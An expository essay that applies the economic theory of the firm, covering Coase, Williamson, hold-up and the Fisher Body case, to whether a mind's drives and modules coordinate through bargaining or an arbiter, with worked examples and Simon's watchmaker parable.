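# Markets, hierarchies and the unity of minds: the theory of the firm applied to an agent's parts

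## Why do firms exist when there are markets?

The theory of the firm is the branch of economics that explains why people trade some work on markets and have managers direct other work inside companies. It began with a 1937 article by Ronald Coase, a British economist. From 1971 the American economist Oliver Williamson developed Coase's idea into testable predictions, and both men later won the Nobel prize for economics. They wrote about business, but their reasoning could also apply to anything whose parts might either bargain with one another or take orders, perhaps including a mind. Hunger, fear and ambition pull a person in different directions, and either something in the mind decides among them or a balance emerges without it.

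In this literature, a market coordinates parties through exchange, and each party decides for itself and keeps its own gains. A hierarchy coordinates them through an authority that can direct them.

### What it costs to use a market

The textbooks of Coase's youth described an economy that prices coordinated without central direction. If tin grows scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without anyone telling them to. But inside a company, as Coase observed in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), a workman moves from one department to another because his employer orders him to, not because relative prices have changed. Coase borrowed an image from the economist D. H. Robertson, who had compared firms to "lumps of butter coagulating in a pail of buttermilk", and asked why firms exist at all if prices coordinate production so well.

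Coase answered that using prices has costs. A buyer has to find out what the prices are, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. In a later article, quoted in lecture notes from San José State University, Coase added the work of finding a trading partner and checking that the partner keeps his word. Economists now call these transaction costs, meaning the costs of arranging, monitoring and enforcing an exchange, as distinct from producing the goods.

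A firm saves some of these costs by replacing many contracts with one. The worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow an employer's directions within stated limits. This suits a buyer who cannot yet know what he will want. A shopkeeper who needs help for the coming year cannot list every task in January, and the assistant may not much mind which of several jobs he does on a given day, so they leave the details for the shopkeeper to decide during the year. Coase thought the arrangement mattered more for labour than for goods, because a buyer of goods can usually state the main items in advance.

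Coase considered other explanations and found them weak. If firms existed because people enjoyed taking orders, workers would accept lower pay to have a boss, but most people seem to prefer being their own master. If firms existed because people enjoyed giving orders, bosses would pay to direct others, but mostly they are paid to do it. A sales tax does favour firms, because it applies to sales between companies but not to transfers between departments of the same company, but Coase doubted that such measures had created firms.

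Why, then, does one giant firm not do everything? Because direction has costs too, and Coase expected them to rise as a firm grows. The manager's attention stretches thinner, mistakes multiply, and the work spreads over more places and more unlike tasks. So a firm expands until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying out that transaction on the open market, or as much as another firm would spend on organising it. Take a furniture maker who spends $40 a load on haggling over planks and inspecting them, and who could supervise a saw of his own for $25 a load. He starts sawing. If supervising a logging crew as well would then cost him $60 a load, against $40 for dealing with a timber merchant, he buys his logs. (What exactly goes wrong inside large firms is a harder puzzle, and Williamson's solution to it comes later.)

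For decades the idea was of little use. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) recalls that the appeal to transaction costs had earned a "well deserved bad name", because an economist could always find one to explain any arrangement after the fact. To be useful, the theory had to predict which transactions would go badly on a market.

### When a contract becomes dangerous

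Williamson's account starts with the bounded rationality of the people who write contracts. They aim to act rationally, but their foresight, knowledge and computation are limited. He took the idea from Herbert Simon, who called such behaviour "intendedly rational, but only limitedly so". Every complex contract therefore has gaps. Two companies that sign a ten-year supply contract, for example, cannot foresee everything that will happen in those ten years.

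Some people are also opportunistic, meaning they pursue their own interest by deceit or by breaking the spirit of an agreement. Williamson grants that most people keep their word most of the time, without calculating whether it pays. He is concerned with the exceptions, when an unexpected event puts a lot of money at stake and one side finds it profitable to insist on the letter of the contract.

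The remaining condition is asset specificity, the degree to which an investment that supports the trade loses value when its owner moves it to another use or partner. A die that stamps the door of one car model is highly specific, and so is a factory next to its only customer. Tadelis and Williamson (2012), in their handbook chapter *Transaction Cost Economics*, point out that specificity can also arise without anyone choosing to invest, as when two parties who work together pick up knowledge that is useful only to each other. Many suppliers may compete for a contract at first, but once the winner has built its special equipment, supplier and customer depend on each other, and competition no longer protects either. Williamson calls this change the fundamental transformation.

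Each condition is fairly harmless without the others. Parties with perfect foresight could write a contract for every event. Parties who never cheat could simply promise to adjust fairly to whatever happened, though they might still need someone to direct them. A buyer of standard screws who dislikes his supplier's behaviour can switch to another. If nothing changed, the original terms would keep working. Problems arise when something happens that the contract doesn't cover, the stakes are large, the courts can't fill the gap quickly or knowledgeably, and neither side can leave without a loss. Once one party has made an investment that is worth little elsewhere, its partner can then demand better terms, which economists call hold-up.

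*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) is the standard statement of the problem. In one of its examples, which the lecture slides *Competitive Contracting Process* reproduce, a publisher agrees to pay a printer $5,500 a day, and the printer then buys a special press for which he would otherwise have little use. To complete the example, suppose that the printing is worth $6,500 a day to the publisher and that no other printer has a suitable press. The press costs the printer $3,600 a day in loan payments and $1,500 a day to run. At the agreed price, he clears $400 a day and the publisher gains $1,000, so the deal creates $1,400 a day in total.

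Now suppose the press is in place, and the best alternative customer would pay only $3,000 a day. The printer owes the loan payments either way. The publisher wants a new page size that the contract does not mention, reopens the terms and offers $3,100. The printer does better to accept than to switch customers, but he loses $2,000 a day on his investment. The publisher can threaten to take up to the difference between the agreed price and the next-best offer, here $2,500 a day. Klein, Crawford and Alchian call this difference the appropriable quasi-rent.

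The publisher need not be so ruthless for the deal to fail. Suppose the two renegotiate in a friendly spirit and split evenly what they gain by staying together, which is $6,500 less $3,000, or $3,500 a day. The new price is then $4,750, and after running costs and loan payments the printer still loses $350 a day. If he sees this coming he never buys the press. Nobody has cheated anybody, and $1,400 a day of possible gain has gone. (The threat can run the other way too, since a printer who stops the press an hour before the deadline has a hold on the publisher.)

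This problem has several solutions. The publisher could buy the press and let the printer operate it. Alternatively, the printer could trust the publisher's promises if a bad reputation among printers would hurt the publisher enough. The publisher could also buy the printing business and run it as a department, so that a manager decides the page size and the daily price becomes an entry in the firm's own accounts. Economists call buying a supplier or a customer vertical integration.

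### Adapting alone and adapting together

The concern about hold-up rests on a broader view that the main purpose of organisation is adaptation to change. Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist, and Chester Barnard, who wrote about organisations from his experience of running one, both held this view in the 1930s and 1940s, but they had different kinds of adaptation in mind. Hayek admired how people in a market adjust separately to a change in price without needing to know its cause. Tadelis and Williamson give the example of 2008, when petrol prices rose sharply and carmakers began to invest in vehicles that used other fuels. Barnard admired adjustment that managers bring about deliberately, so that several parts change together and still fit one another.

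Autonomous adaptation works well when each party can respond sensibly to a price by itself, but badly when one party's best response depends on what another does at the same time. Boeing outsourced an unusually large share of the work on its 787 airliner, and in late 2007 the programme fell badly behind because the suppliers were busy with their own problems. In 2009 Boeing bought the supplier of the fuselage, which Tadelis and Williamson say relieved the problem. They chose the case to illustrate their theory, and an aircraft can be late for many reasons, but the case shows the kind of trouble that Barnard's managers are meant to prevent.

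Williamson uses "governance" to mean an arrangement that keeps order in a transaction, and he describes each form of it along three dimensions. Incentive intensity is the extent to which each party keeps the net profit of its own work. Administrative control is the power of a common boss to direct both sides and settle their disputes. The third dimension is the contract law that applies. Courts hear disputes between firms, but they generally leave disputes between departments to the company, which acts as its own final court of appeal.

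| Dimension | Market | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive intensity | Strong | Weak |
| Administrative control | Weak | Strong |
| Contract law | Strong: courts enforce the terms | Weak: courts stay out and the firm settles its own disputes |

The entries in each column belong together. A manager whose bonus depends only on her own department's profit will resist a change that helps the company at her department's expense. Firms therefore keep incentives weak partly on purpose, to make people readier to go along with the coordinator. Tadelis and Williamson call strong incentives under strong central control a recipe for conflict, and they leave that cell of their own table empty. Weak incentives with weak control do occur, in contracts where the buyer refunds the supplier's costs and adds a fee.

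Many real arrangements fall between markets and firms. In *Comparative Economic Organization* (1991), Williamson treated these hybrids as a distinct form with its own type of contract law. They include franchises and long-term supply contracts with special safeguards, such as the thirty-two-year coal contract between the Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company that Tadelis and Williamson cite. The partners remain separate firms and keep much of their own profit, but they accept audits, agree on an arbitrator, or each put something valuable at risk so that neither gains by walking out. Hybrids give up some of a market's incentives for better coordination, but they keep sharper incentives than a firm has, and so their partners cooperate less readily.

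### The prediction

Williamson's central claim, the alignment hypothesis, is that each transaction tends to end up under the form of governance that handles it at the lowest cost. Standard goods that need no special investment are traded on the market. As assets become more specific to a transaction, and disturbances more likely to need a joint response, governance moves from markets through hybrids to hierarchy.

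Tadelis and Williamson put the argument into a small mathematical model. In it, *s* is the chance that a buyer cannot replace its supplier when trouble comes, and *r* is the chance of trouble that the contract does not cover. Costly readjustment happens only when both are true, with probability *x* = *s* × *r*. A supplier on a market controls its own work, so it is better at cutting its production costs. In their numerical example, its effort to cut them is twice as effective as it would be in a hierarchy. But readjustment costs 2 units on a market and only 1 in a hierarchy, plus up to 4 more in either case. The extra cost rises with the share of its own production cost that the supplier bears, because a supplier with more at stake haggles harder.

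They then find the payment scheme that leaves the largest total gain under each form of governance. Leaving out the constant terms that both forms share, this gain is 2 − 6*x* + 2*x*² on a market. In a hierarchy it is ½ − 5*x* + 8*x*² when *x* is below one quarter, and −*x* when *x* is one quarter or more.

| Chance of costly readjustment (*x*) | Gain on a market | Gain in a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
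| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.75 | −1.38 | −0.75 |
| 1 | −2.00 | −1.00 |

The market and the hierarchy do equally well when the product of *s* and *r* is one half. The market is better below that, and the hierarchy above it. Because *s* and *r* multiply, specificity does no harm when the contract covers everything, nor does an incomplete contract when the buyer has other suppliers to turn to. If trouble comes less than half the time, the market is better in this example however specific the assets are. The model also shows that weak incentives and central control reinforce each other, which Williamson's verbal argument had left obscure. Once the product reaches one quarter, the best hierarchy pays the supplier's costs in full and gives it no reason to economise.

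The model assumes much of what one might want it to explain. Tadelis and Williamson assume that readjustment costs less under a common boss, and they give arguments to support this. They also assume that softening incentives saves more on readjustment in a hierarchy than in a market, but concede that they have no deeper derivation of this premise. They then work out what follows if hierarchies do have these advantages.

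### How the prediction has fared

Economists have tested the alignment hypothesis many times, mostly by asking whether companies make their more specialised inputs and buy the rest. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson cited a 2008 review by Jeffrey Macher and Barak Richman, put the number of tests at more than 800 by 2006, and called the results broadly corroborative. Tadelis and Williamson cite the same review but count over 900 published papers from 1980 to 2004, so the two figures evidently cover different things. Williamson, who founded the theory, reported both figures, but he could also quote outsiders such as the industrial economist Michael Whinston, who called the theory one of the field's great empirical successes.

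Most studies find that market dealing does worse, relative to internal organisation, as assets become more specific or transactions more complex. But as Tadelis and Williamson acknowledge in a footnote, these studies usually cannot measure how much the cost of each form changes. When a firm makes its own specialised part, researchers infer from that choice that making it was cheaper than buying it. There is therefore much less evidence about the costs than about the pattern they are supposed to produce. An early attempt to estimate the costs themselves, by Scott Masten and two colleagues in 1991, used the purchasing decisions of a single large naval shipbuilder.

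Some well-documented industries do not even show the pattern. *The boundaries of the firm revisited* (Holmstrom and Roberts, 1998) describes Japanese carmakers whose suppliers design specialised parts and own the dies for making them. American carmakers traditionally kept such design work in-house, or at least owned the dies, as one would expect if they feared hold-up. The Japanese contracts are short and vague and do not fix prices, yet the relationships last. Over eleven years, only three of about 150 firms dropped out of Toyota's association of leading suppliers. The American steelmaker Nucor bought all its scrap from a single outside company for more than a decade, with a pricing formula and about six months' notice of termination as its formal protection.

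Holmstrom and Roberts call the Japanese pattern "directly at odds" with transaction cost theory. They explain it by repeated dealing. A carmaker that squeezes one supplier will need that supplier again for the next model, and the other suppliers will hear of it through their association. Williamson could answer that these are hybrids, his term for long-term relationships with safeguards. But if repeated dealing can protect even very specific investments, then specificity alone predicts only that some protection will be needed, not that it will be a common boss.

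### The case of Fisher Body

For twenty years the best-known illustration of hold-up was General Motors' purchase of the car-body maker Fisher Body in 1926. Klein, Crawford and Alchian introduced the case to the literature in 1978, and Benjamin Klein elaborated it in later articles. In Klein's version, Fisher Body had a ten-year contract to supply General Motors at cost plus 17.6 per cent, which became lucrative when demand for closed cars rose sharply. Fisher Body earned its percentage on wages and freight, so it used too much labour and put its factories far from the General Motors assembly plants. General Motors found this intolerable and bought the company.

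Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, examined court records and company papers and concluded that no hold-up had taken place. General Motors had owned 60 per cent of Fisher Body since 1919 and bought the other 40 per cent in 1926. A voting trust kept the company largely independent for the first five years, but by 1924 three of the Fisher brothers sat on the General Motors board. Coase also found that Fisher Body's factories were close to those of General Motors. The body plants it built from 1922 to 1925 included one near the Buick and Chevrolet works in Flint, another near the Olds plant in Lansing, and others beside Chevrolet plants from New York to California. He found no evidence of the wasteful use of labour in the testimony that Klein had cited.

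Two other historical studies appeared in the same issue of the journal. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, found trust rather than opportunism in the years before the merger. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, attributed the purchase mainly to managers' fear that the Fisher brothers would leave, and to trouble financing new plants. In a 2007 reply, quoted by Peter Klein (2007) in *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase*, Benjamin Klein still maintained that Fisher Body held up General Motors, and dated the event to 1922. Coase had in effect accused him in 2006 of making up the story to fit the theory, according to the summary in *Klein v. Coase III* (2007).

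Coase is more convincing about where the plants were, since he can name the towns. But he quotes testimony that is awkward for both sides. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors at the time of the purchase, recalled that Fisher Body had been unwilling to put its own capital into plants next to the assembly lines, and that this had been a considerable handicap. The printer shows the same reluctance about his press. Yet the companies did not need to merge to settle the dispute. In at least one case General Motors paid for the plant itself, and in 1922 the two companies agreed that General Motors should own such plants and lease them to Fisher Body. Coase had heard about similar arrangements from businessmen in 1932, and what he heard persuaded him that long contracts and concern for future business usually keep specific investments safe. He pointed to A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee firm that made frames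 for General Motors on highly specialised machinery and stayed independent, on good terms with its customer, for decades.

Full ownership did not end the threats either. In 1934, eight years after the merger, the Fisher brothers threatened to leave General Motors together, which William du Pont described as "almost a hold up", according to *The holdup game* (2020). General Motors could buy the factories, but the brothers could still withdraw their skill and their loyalty to one another.

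The theory has hundreds of other tests behind it, so losing its proponents' favourite anecdote does not refute it. But the loss does weaken the case for reasoning directly from a specific investment to a merger.

### From companies to minds

Coase and Williamson could assume that a company keeps what it earns, can refuse a deal, can enforce its contracts in court, and has someone to decide whether to make a part or buy it. Hunger can't save earnings or move to another body. But hunger and fear still compete for control of the same legs, and settling the conflict takes time and effort whether or not anything in the mind is in charge. Do a mind's parts then face the choice that General Motors and Fisher Body faced, between dealing with each other as separate parties and answering to a common authority?

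## What would count as a market or a firm inside a mind?

The nearest thing a mind has to a transaction is a transfer of control over something that several of its parts share. For example, when hunger pulls an animal towards berries and fear pulls it away from a fox, control of its legs either passes from one drive to the other or stays where it is. The parts may also share attention, energy or working memory, which holds small amounts of information for a short time, such as a phone number while a person dials it.

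The two kinds of part that matter here are modules and subagents. A module has much denser connections within itself than with the rest of the mind, as the brain regions that process sight do. A subagent is a part that one can usefully describe as having its own goal, such as a motivational drive like hunger. The visual system is a module but not a subagent, because saying that it wants something explains little about it.

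The handover fits a 1932 definition of a transaction rather well. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson quotes the American economist John R. Commons, who wrote that the basic unit of economic activity must contain conflict, mutuality and order. Hunger and fear conflict over control of the legs. They also have a common interest, since neither gains if the animal hesitates in the open until the fox arrives. Order comes from something in the animal's make-up that usually settles the conflict quickly.

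| In the theory of the firm | Counterpart in a mind | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | A handover of control over a shared resource | Fear takes over the legs from hunger |
| Transaction cost | The time, energy and mistakes that go into settling who has control | The animal hesitates in the open |
| Specific asset | A skill or representation useful to only one partner | A courtship song, which serves mating and little else |
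| Gap in a contract | A conflict that no inherited or learned rule covers | Berries beside an unfamiliar animal |
| Incentive intensity | The degree to which a part's future control depends on its own results | A habit that found food gets its way sooner next time |
| Authority | The power to override a part | A diver holds her breath against the urge to inhale |

In a market, a drive can refuse to give up control of the legs, and if it does give way, it gets something in return, perhaps an earlier turn in the evening, and keeps what it gets. Competition alone is not enough for a market, because if the drive with the stronger signal simply gets the legs, the weaker one receives nothing and has no chance to refuse. A hierarchy needs an arbiter, a part or process that settles which subagent or module gets control. The arbiter must be able to direct the others in cases that no fixed rule covers,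 as Coase's shopkeeper directs his assistant. Subagents that act together by agreement or mutual adjustment, without a standing arbiter, form a coalition.

A smooth handover from one drive to another looks much the same from the outside under any of these arrangements, but each should produce different evidence. If the drives compete on strength, only their current signals affect which one wins. If they form a coalition and trade, a drive that gave way in the morning should do better in the evening than its signal alone would explain. If an arbiter decides, a separate part should be able to stop both drives, and damage to that part should disrupt the handovers but leave each drive intact.

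### Where the translation strains

It is more useful to measure a part's specificity by the value it would lose in moving to another partner within the same animal than by the value it would lose outside the animal. No part can leave the animal, so the second measure would make every part totally specific, and the theory would predict hierarchy everywhere. Suppose that a bird's mental map of a valley is worth 10 units to its search for food and would be worth 9 to its search for water. Moving the map from one use to the other loses a tenth of its value. A courtship song worth 10 units to mating and 1 to anything else is more specific, because moving it loses nine tenths.

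Sight is closer to the map than to the song, because hunger, thirst and fear all rely on it. These drives can use the same picture at once. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, who proposed in *Markets and Computation* (1988) that computer programs should buy and sell computing resources, observe that information does not run out as a physical stock does. But the drives can't point the eyes in different directions at once, so the transaction to study is one drive handing control of the gaze to another.

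Yet no drive has another visual system to turn to. In the model by Tadelis and Williamson, specificity is the chance that a buyer cannot replace its supplier, and by that measure sight is as specific as possible. In industry, a supplier that is hard to replace usually depends on its customer too. In a mind, the dependence can run one way, since every drive needs the visual system but it depends on none of them. A firm in that position could raise its price. Calling sight generic therefore assumes that the visual system has nothing to gain by withholding its service, which seems reasonable for sight but may not hold for every module.

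Timing can also make a generic part specific for a moment, and Williamson lists temporal specificity as one kind. A hand about to catch a ball, for instance, depends on what these particular eyes detect in that half-second. Williamson adds that specificity depends partly on design, since a company can often redesign a product to need less specialised equipment if it accepts a worse product. An animal that picks up everything with the same all-purpose grip makes a similar trade-off.

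The lack of a court causes a different problem. Williamson, following the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, values courts mainly as a last resort that limits what each side can threaten. If fear lets hunger control the legs now in exchange for a turn later, nothing outside the animal can hold hunger to the deal, although some bargains may enforce themselves, as a later section discusses. Williamson's market needs both strong contract law and strong incentives. By that standard a mind contains no markets, and a coalition of drives is neither his market nor his hierarchy. The hundreds of studies of whether firms make or buy their parts are therefore weaker evidence about coalitions and arbiters than they first appear.

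Fixed wiring can enforce some rules that would otherwise need a court. Miller and Drexler point out that a computer system can make it impossible to break its rules, whereas human law can only penalise a breach. Similarly, the brainstem briefly stops a person's breathing during a swallow, so no agreement between the throat and the lungs is needed.

The analogy with markets and firms is weakest where it assumes that each part keeps its own gains. When a hungry animal eats, the sugar enters blood that feeds every organ, and no share is set aside for hunger. Miller and Drexler found the same problem in software. If one user owns the machine and all the programs that charge for their services, they write, money only circulates inside the system. This uses some computation and, they hope, provides information that helps to coordinate the work. Such prices resemble those that a company sets between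 its own departments. Hold-up makes little sense in such a system, because no terms would leave any part better off.

Learning might create something like earnings. If a part that has done well gets more control next time, its record works a little like retained profit. Researchers could then ask whether a part's share of control follows its own results or those of the whole animal. The more closely it follows the part's own, the stronger the incentives are in Williamson's sense. (Parts with earnings to protect might also have a reason to deceive, which is a question for a later section.)

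An agent's parts may be able to trade even if they are much simpler than people. Miller and Drexler worried that programs are much simpler than human traders, so they looked at laboratory auctions in which people could communicate only through bids and acceptances. Trading in these auctions used neither language nor most other human abilities. The participants were still human, however, so the experiments suggest only that trading may need few human abilities.

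### The homunculus regress

Coase could simply say that the shopkeeper decides, because he wasn't trying to explain how shopkeepers think, but an explanation of a mind has to say how the arbiter inside it decides. If the arbiter weighs hunger against fear as a person would, it has wants and beliefs of its own to reconcile, and it needs another arbiter inside it to do so. Philosophers call the imagined inner person a homunculus, Latin for "little man", and the endless series of them the homunculus regress.

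An arbiter escapes the regress if it does much less than the mind it helps to explain. A circuit that compares two signals and passes on the larger has no wants to reconcile, but it also has no authority, because the stronger signal still always wins. To have authority, an arbiter must make a difference to the outcome, and a very simple rule can do that. Suppose that hunger and fear send signals that hover around 50, and which one is stronger changes every second. A rule that keeps the current drive in control until its rival leads by 10 would stop the constant switching. This rule sometimes leaves the weaker drive in control, yet it is clearly too simple to be another mind.

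A simple arbiter has to work from summaries, however, which limits the agreements it can enforce. Williamson argues that when one company buys another, their promises about how they will share control and profits would hold only if an arbiter who cost nothing to use knew everything relevant that the two sides know. An arbiter with access to all the information behind every drive would be nearly as complicated as the rest of the mind, and the regress would threaten again.

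Designers of artificial systems face this choice directly. *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) describes several weaknesses of a hierarchy of programs. If the program at the top receives all the raw data, it becomes a bottleneck. Summaries lighten its load but may leave out a detail that turns out to matter. If the top program fails, the whole structure may lose its cohesion.

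In 1979 the computer scientist Mark Fox described several kinds of hierarchy, which differ in how much they concentrate decisions at the top. As Horling and Lesser summarise his scheme, a simple hierarchy gives every decision to one member. In a uniform hierarchy, each level decides what it can and passes the rest upwards. A multi-divisional hierarchy gives each division full control of its product, while a higher body evaluates the divisions and guides them. A mind organised in either of the last two ways could have an arbiter that seldom acted. If we counted how often a suspected arbiter intervened, we would therefore underestimate its authority, which consists in what it could override.

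### Who has already applied the theory

Fox took the comparison further in a 1981 paper that treated distributed computer systems, in which several programs share a job and exchange messages, as organisations. He considered how such a system should divide and control its work given complex tasks, uncertainty and limited resources, conditions close to those that Simon and Williamson stressed for people. Decker and Lesser, in *Task Environment Centered Design of Organizations* (1994), cite Fox for the observation that no single form of organisation is best in every environment. His work shows that organisation theory can classify the designs of computer systems and help a programmer choose among them. Because a programmer makes the choice, this is not evidence that parts without a designer would settle into the same forms.

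Miller and Drexler applied Coase's argument to software. Each exchange requires negotiation and accounting, which would outweigh the gains from very small exchanges. If agreeing on a price takes 5 units of processor time, trading makes no sense for a service worth 2 units, but the overhead is minor for a service worth 500. Miller and Drexler therefore expected small programs to group into "firms" and large ones to trade, giving "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". They explain firms by the size of transactions and give no role to specific assets. They argue from economics and the growing complexity of computers, and they used part of the paper to explain why nobody had yet built such a system.

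*Modeling the Performance of Organizational Structures* applies the same mathematics to firms and computer systems. It uses models of waiting lines to rank two kinds of hierarchy and two kinds of market by their costs of production, coordination and vulnerability. The rankings follow from the models' assumptions. They are also consistent with major changes in how American businesses organised themselves and with the evolution of computer architectures, but those changes had already happened, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

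*Artificial Organisations* (2026) compares bounded rationality in people with the limited context window of a language model, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The comparison gives a good reason to divide a large task among several models, but it does not show whether those models should trade with one another or take orders.

The most direct use of Coase is in *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026), a preprint on how to build an AI system whose parts would lose out by behaving badly. Chai wants the parts to compete for computing resources, and uses Coase's reasoning to explain why the system's parameters, its adjustable numbers, should not all compete individually. Competition requires signals, evaluations and calculations, and if every neuron competed, this overhead would swamp the useful work. Chai therefore proposes grouping parameters into modules that coordinate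 internally and compete with one another. Each module's boundary should fall where the marginal cost of coordinating inside equals the marginal cost of competing outside.

Chai measures neither of these costs. The preprint reports no experiments and takes much of its account of competition from four companion manuscripts. Its central example is a thought experiment in which the system makes up a plausible answer. The knowledge module detects a conflict with its stored facts and imposes a cost on the module that helped produce the answer. Over time, honest answers become the less costly strategy. The example describes how the mechanism should work if the modules detect the conflict and impose the right cost. Chai acknowledges that competition could also settle into a bad pattern, such as bland answers that impose little cost on any module.

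The proposed design also doesn't use the marginal rule. A human designer fixes five modules in advance, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation. Chai argues that the system could not learn how many it needs, any more than players can learn the number of players in a game by playing it. But Coase's firms do change in number as they merge, split and buy their suppliers. To get five modules from Coase's rule, Chai would have to show that adding a sixth, or merging two, would use more resources than it saves. According to the preprint, one of the companion studies found that the links between modules adapt, and that tasks heavy in exploration reshaped them around the exploration module. But the boundaries of the modules stayed where the designer had put them.

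Chai also borrows a very broad definition of a market from the economist Steven Cheung, who counted customs and courtesies as transactions, including a child's smile that earns a sweet. This definition makes even the designer's fixed rules part of the market, such as the suggested rule that every module gets at least 5 per cent of the resources. One can define a market that way, but then no discovery about a mind could show that it was organised as a firm rather than a market.

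### Predictions that could fail

Economists had the same trouble. Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, traces the whole approach to the tautology that firms do whatever they can organise more cheaply than a market can. In the same way, whether a brain has an arbiter or relies on bargaining, one could say that the alternative would have been less efficient. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson asks for predictions and counts a cost as relevant only if it differs between the arrangements being compared.

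A prediction about minds also needs something that pushes them towards the more efficient arrangement. Managers can reorganise a company, and competitors may put it out of business if they don't. In a mind, the pressure would have to come from evolution, learning or a designer. Each can be slow and can build only on what is already there, so an inefficient arrangement might last a long time.

Researchers would have to measure the conditions separately from the organisation they are supposed to explain, to avoid explaining everything after the fact. To measure specificity, they could silence one partner and record how much of a skill's usefulness survives in the animal's other pursuits. To measure joint disturbances, they could adapt the approach of Decker and Lesser, who simulated sets of tasks and varied the probability that one task affects another in given ways. They set it at 0.2 for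 nearly decomposable tasks, whose parts interact weakly, and at 0.8 for less decomposable ones. The equivalent for a mind would be the probability that when one part has to change what it is doing, another must change too. Researchers could then look for central direction by silencing a suspected arbiter and checking whether the parts still coordinate.

| Prediction | A finding that would count against it |
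|---|---|
| Among parts that often have to change together, central direction increases with specificity | Arbiters direct generic and specific partners to the same extent |
| Among specific partners, central direction increases with disturbances that need a joint response | Partners that face constant novelty coordinate equally well without the arbiter |
| Specific partners in a stable setting manage with fixed links | Central direction is just as strong where nothing ever changes |
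| Generic services such as sight stay autonomous | An arbiter reserves visual processing for one drive at a time |
| Parts under strong central direction have weak incentives | A part's own record decides its future control even though an arbiter routinely overrides it |

The prediction about stable settings follows from the multiplication in Tadelis and Williamson's model, where specificity does no harm if the contract covers everything. Swallowing and breathing are an example, since the same link works at every meal. The prediction also helps distinguish the theory from a simpler idea, that central control is scarce and an animal stops using it for whatever it has practised enough. The simpler idea implies that two equally practised skills should be equally free of supervision. If the same new disturbance then affected both, the transaction cost theory predicts that central direction would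 return more strongly to the skill tied to a single partner.

The legs are a harder case. Every drive can use them, so they are a generic resource, which the theory would leave to competition. Yet they seem an obvious place for an arbiter, because only one drive can use them at a time. If brains concentrate central direction on the legs and the gaze and leave specific partnerships alone, incompatible uses explain the pattern better than transaction costs do. A defender of the theory could reply that an animal halfway across a clearing has invested in its course and would lose by turning round, which makes the legs specific for the moment. That may be right, but the defender would have to measure the loss before looking for the arbiter, and then show that central direction weakens when the animal would lose little by turning round.

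## Where do the boundaries between a mind's parts fall?

These predictions rest on the assumption that hunger, fear and sight are separate parts. To test them, a researcher needs a way to tell where one part ends and the next begins. Herbert Simon, from whom Williamson took the idea of bounded rationality, offered one in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He argued that most complex things consist of parts within parts, and that the strength of the interactions shows where the boundaries lie.

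### The two watchmakers

Simon used a parable to explain why complex things would have such parts. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora first builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and finally joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

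Suppose that each time a watchmaker adds a part, the phone has a 1 per cent chance of interrupting him. Tempus has to make 1,000 additions in a row, and succeeds about 43 times in a million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 units (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but about nine in ten of his attempts at a unit succeed. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch.

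An exact calculation gives about half that. Let *p* be the chance of an interruption and E(*n*) the average number of additions it takes to get *n* in a row. To reach *n*, a watchmaker first reaches *n* − 1 and then makes one more addition, and with probability *p* he starts again. So E(*n*) = E(*n* − 1) + 1 + *p* × E(*n*), which gives E(*n*) = (1/(1 − *p*)ⁿ − 1)/*p*. For Tempus this is about 2,316,000 additions. Hora needs 10.57 additions for each unit and about 1,174 for the watch, so Tempus takes about 1,970 times as long. If each addition takes ten seconds, Hora finishes in three and a quarter hours and Tempus in 268 days of continuous work.

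Simon's figure is too high because he counted only five additions for each of Hora's attempts, about half the true average of 9.6. Five is about right for an attempt that a phone call interrupts, but nine attempts in ten succeed and take all ten additions.

| Chance of interruption at each addition | Additions per watch, Tempus | Additions per watch, Hora |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,720 | 1,116 |
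| 1 per cent | 2,316,000 | 1,174 |

Hora has to do extra work to join his units together, so Tempus would be faster if the phone rang less often than about once in 5,000 additions.

Simon meant the parable to apply to evolution, where parts come together by chance rather than by design. Most combinations fall apart, and the stable ones survive to become the material for larger combinations. He warned against taking the numbers seriously, because the assumptions behind them are unrealistic, but he concluded that, of all possible complex forms, those made of stable smaller units are the ones that have had time to evolve. An evolved mind would then probably contain parts that were useful before the whole existed.

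### Fast inside, slow between

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the elements within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with one another. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Inside, well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles.

The smallest version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. The table below shows, for each pair of cubicles, how fast one warms, in degrees an hour, for every degree by which the other is hotter. The numbers are invented.

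| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The large numbers form two blocks, one for each room. Suppose the two cubicles in room A start at 28 and 20 degrees, and the two in room B at 14 and 10. After two hours, those in room A are at 23.6 and 23.5 degrees and those in room B at 12.5 and 12.4. The temperature within each room is now almost even, but the rooms are still 11 degrees apart. That difference takes about 100 hours to shrink to a fifth of a degree.

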